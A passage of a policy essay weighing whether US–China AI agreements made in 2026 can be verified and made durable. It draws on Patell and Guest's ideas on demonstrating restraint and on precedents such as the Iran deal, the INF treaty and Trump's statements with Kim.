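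China has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to other members, so it does not object to inspectors in principle. But none of the AI agreements it made with the United States in 2026 publicly provides for inspections.

### Showing restraint

A state may also need to convince others that it won't abuse AI it is allowed to have. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. China would face much the same problem if it took the lead in AI.

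A penalty for breaking a commitment may look large today but seem trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger. Intentions also change, either because new people take office, as in a Chinese succession, or because power changes the people already there.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word than in simply spending money to prove good faith. Spending works poorly because an aggressive state would gladly do the same to avoid being attacked before it was ready. To take on a recoverable cost, a state could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host might seize them if it broke its promise. China would have trouble doing this with advanced American chips, because new US restrictions are meant to stop Chinese companies from using them in overseas data centres.

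Some of their other ideas would not suit China well. Giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force reassures foreigners because Congress can refuse a president, but the NPC Standing Committee is very unlikely to refuse Xi. China could more plausibly publish rules for military AI, promote officers known for caution, and hold talks regularly enough for others to notice if its intentions change. Patell and Guest think such measures are weak individually but might be enough together.

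### Would Washington keep its side?

China has little reason to accept these costs if it expects the next American president to cancel the deal.

The Iran nuclear agreement, which China helped negotiate, is the most worrying precedent because the United States left it even though verification was working. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was staying within the limits. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Trump needed no vote to leave because Barack Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty.

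US membership in the Paris Agreement has changed with the party in the White House. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Withdrawing does not return what the other side has already given up, even if an American official could fairly say that the United States withdrew openly and did not breach the agreement in secret.

Chip controls create a different doubt. Washington issued its restrictions on overseas data centres on 16 November, when Xi was about to host Trump, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Washington had not publicly promised to stop tightening its controls, and China had proposed its own AI export controls only weeks earlier. Even so, Chinese officials could see that a friendly summit would not protect them from new restrictions. New controls might also reduce what China gains from an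 AI agreement and so weaken its reason to comply. Negotiators could reduce this risk by stating in the agreement whether new chip controls would entitle China to suspend any of its obligations.

American AI policy has also shifted within Trump's present term. His administration opposed restrictions on developers in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, which it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. Trump then issued an executive order on voluntary government review of models before release, according to ChinaFile. Another president could revoke that order in a day.

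Congress could make an American promise more durable by approving it. A president who doubts that the Senate would consent to a treaty can instead seek approval from a simple majority in each chamber, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. Democrats are about to control both chambers, so an AI agreement would need support from Trump's opponents to win approval. That support would make the agreement harder for a Democratic successor to disown, though a later president might still withdraw.

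An unreliable United States can make China less reliable too. A Chinese leader who expects a deal to collapse in 2029 has less reason to pass up a secret advantage in 2028.

### Does friendship between leaders help?

Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their rapport lets them settle disputes that would otherwise remain unresolved between ministries for months.

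Basing an agreement on Trump's friendship with Xi also makes it easier to attack. Trump's successor won't inherit the friendship and may present any AI deal as a favour between two strongmen. If Chinese officials regard the deal as Trump's personal policy, they may stop working on it as his term runs out.

Much depends on what the leaders do with the goodwill. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev came to like each other, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and inspectors checked compliance for 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, long after both men had left office and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

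Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un also exchanged warm letters and met three times in 2018 and 2019. Their joint statement set no deadline and provided for no inspections, and North Korea kept building nuclear weapons.

So far, the Trump–Xi agreements on AI look more like the Korean statement. Trump has until January 2029 to change that. He and Xi could begin by publishing a shared definition of a serious AI incident and naming the offices that will answer the line.
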